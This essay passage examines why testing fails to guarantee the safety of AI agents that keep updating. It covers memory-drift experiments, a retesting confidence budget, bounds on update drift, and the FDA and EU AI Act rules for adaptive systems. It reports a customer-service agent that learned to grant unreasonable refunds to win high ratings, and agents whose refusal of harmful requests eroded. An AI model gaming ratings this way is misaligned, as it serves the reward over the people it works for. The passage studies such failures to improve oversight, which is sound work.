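Shao and colleagues tested another agent, which handled customer service in a 100-round simulation and kept a memory of past cases and ratings. They gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had refunded a customer with an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure a failure rate well, but the change can be explained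 from the logs, and no one could have predicted it from the earlier checks.

Reading the updated system does not always reveal the problem either. In a third experiment, an automatic procedure improved the way an agent organised its programming work. The new method, which generated three answers and combined them into one, looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the combining step was biased towards more detailed answers, which were often the more harmful ones.

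Agents can also carry a fault from a safe task to a dangerous one. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a small program for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average across eight models, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. A test that included only the first task would have missed these failures.

Repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%. These percentages come from particular agents built on models from 2025 or earlier, and may not carry over to current ones. More generally, regular checks can give early warning of a gradual decline, but if one customer's rating can suddenly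 change the agent, a check covers only the period until the next rating.

### A confidence budget for an endless series of versions

A developer who cannot predict the effect of an update can test again. Suppose the developer freezes each version, draws fresh random tests from the distribution of real use, and releases the version only if it passes every test. A *false pass* occurs when a version passes even though its failure rate in real use is at least ε.

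If each version's tests allow a 5% chance of a false pass, the chances add up. For 20 versions that all have a failure rate of exactly ε, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer can avoid this by dividing a total risk δ among the versions and giving later ones less:

1. Give version *t* the share δₜ = 6δ/(π²*t*²).
2. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares add up to δ, however many versions there are.
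3. Require *n*ₜ ≥ ln(1/δₜ)/ε clean tests of version *t*. If its failure rate is at least ε, it passes them with probability at most δₜ.
4. The chance of even one false pass in the whole series is then at most δ.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, version 1 needs about 3,500 clean tests, version 10 about 8,100, version 100 about 12,700 and version 1,000 about 17,300. The number grows slowly, with the logarithm of *t*. A developer who knows there will be only 100 versions can give each an equal share of the risk. Each then needs about 7,600 tests, or 760,000 in all, compared with about 1.08 million for the first 100 versions under the open-ended scheme.

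The developer can use all the earlier test results to build a new version, because that version gets fresh tests. A failed version still counts, so if version 4 fails and the developer repairs it, the repaired system is version 5 and needs new tests. The tests must also resemble the requests that each version will receive, which is difficult if people start using a better version for harder tasks.

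### Failures still add up

If every version passes its test, this limits each version's failure rate but not the total number of failures across versions. If each version serves a million requests, a failure rate just below 0.1% allows almost 1,000 failures per version and almost 100,000 over 100 versions.

To keep the expected total finite, the developer must lower the tolerated rate with each version. A rate of 0.1%/*t* for version *t* is not enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. With 0.1%/*t*², the expected total stays below about 1,645, but the number of tests needed grows roughly with *t*². Version 10 needs about 810,000 tests, and version 11 needs slightly more than a million, which is more than the number of requests it will serve.

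This happens with any such schedule. If version *t* serves *N*ₜ requests at a tolerated failure rate εₜ, the tests allow up to *a*ₜ = *N*ₜεₜ expected failures, and the number of tests per request is ln(1/δₜ)/*a*ₜ. For the total expected failures across all versions to stay finite, *a*ₜ must shrink towards zero, so the number of tests per request must grow without limit. If the number of requests doubles with each version, the tolerated rate must fall by more than half per version on average.

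These totals are upper limits. The real failure rates may be far lower, but clean tests alone don't show that.

### Updates that change only a little

An old test result can cover later versions if each update changes the behaviour by a limited amount. Agarwal's threshold classifiers, for example, output 1 if the input is greater than θ and count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester tries the input 0.03 on one of them and gets 1, so its θ is below 0.03. If no update can move θ by more than 0.001, the tester knows without further testing that the next 20 versions are all aligned.

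The same reasoning works for failure rates. If an update changes the verdict on at most a share *d* of requests, the failure rate rises by at most *d*. Suppose tests support a limit of 0.1% for version 1, the first update can change at most 0.05% of the verdicts, and each later update can change at most half as many as the one before. The changes add up to at most 0.1%, so one round of testing and a rule about the updates together limit the failure rate of every later version to 0.2%. If the limits on the updates instead shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without bound, and the resulting limit on the failure rate eventually becomes too high to be useful. Limiting the share of changed verdicts also can't guarantee that every answer stays acceptable, since one changed answer can violate that requirement.

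Comparing two versions can show how much a past update changed. Suppose a developer gives the same 3,000 fresh random requests to both versions and finds that 60 answers differ. If a judge finds all 60 new answers acceptable, the rule of three supports a limit of 0.1% on the share of requests where the update replaced an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. Adding this to the 0.1% limit on the old version's failure rate gives a limit of 0.2% for the new version, and the judge has read 60 answers instead of 3,000. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% risk of error, so the combined limit has a risk of at most 10%. Language models often word the same answer differently each time, which makes unchanged answers harder to recognise.

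Comparing test results before and after updates covers only past updates, so a limit on future changes in behaviour has to come from the update rule. Nobody has a useful limit for large neural networks. Restricting the amount of training does not provide one, because 100 harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Rules for products that keep learning

Regulators face this problem with products they approve before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the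 maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each.

The methods section covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the device, evaluate its performance and update it. The final guidance differs little from the draft, but its title now covers AI-enabled software in general, not only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). Healthcare Dive reports that changes must also stay within the device's intended use, and that the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes for devices. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how other countries could adopt such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

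The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, its term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Providers must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements, and show it again after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, *Article 43.4* (myctrl.tools) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. According to *Recital 128* (European Commission), the first assessment must have covered those changes.

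This rule is law but does not yet bind providers. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies needed the technical standards first.

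Both approaches let a developer avoid Theorem 7 by restricting the updates instead of trying to judge every possible one. The FDA's plans also include retesting by a method agreed in advance. How much a passed retest shows depends on that method, for instance on whether the maker draws fresh test cases for each version or reuses the same ones until the device has adapted to them.

A plan also works best when the effects of a change stay close to its purpose. A plan to retrain a scan reader on images from a new scanner can specify which accuracy to measure. A plan to train a general-purpose language model on programming tasks would probably have specified programming tests, but Betley and colleagues found the damage elsewhere. The FDA has not settled how to treat medical devices built on such models. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them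 afterwards, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with widely differing advice.
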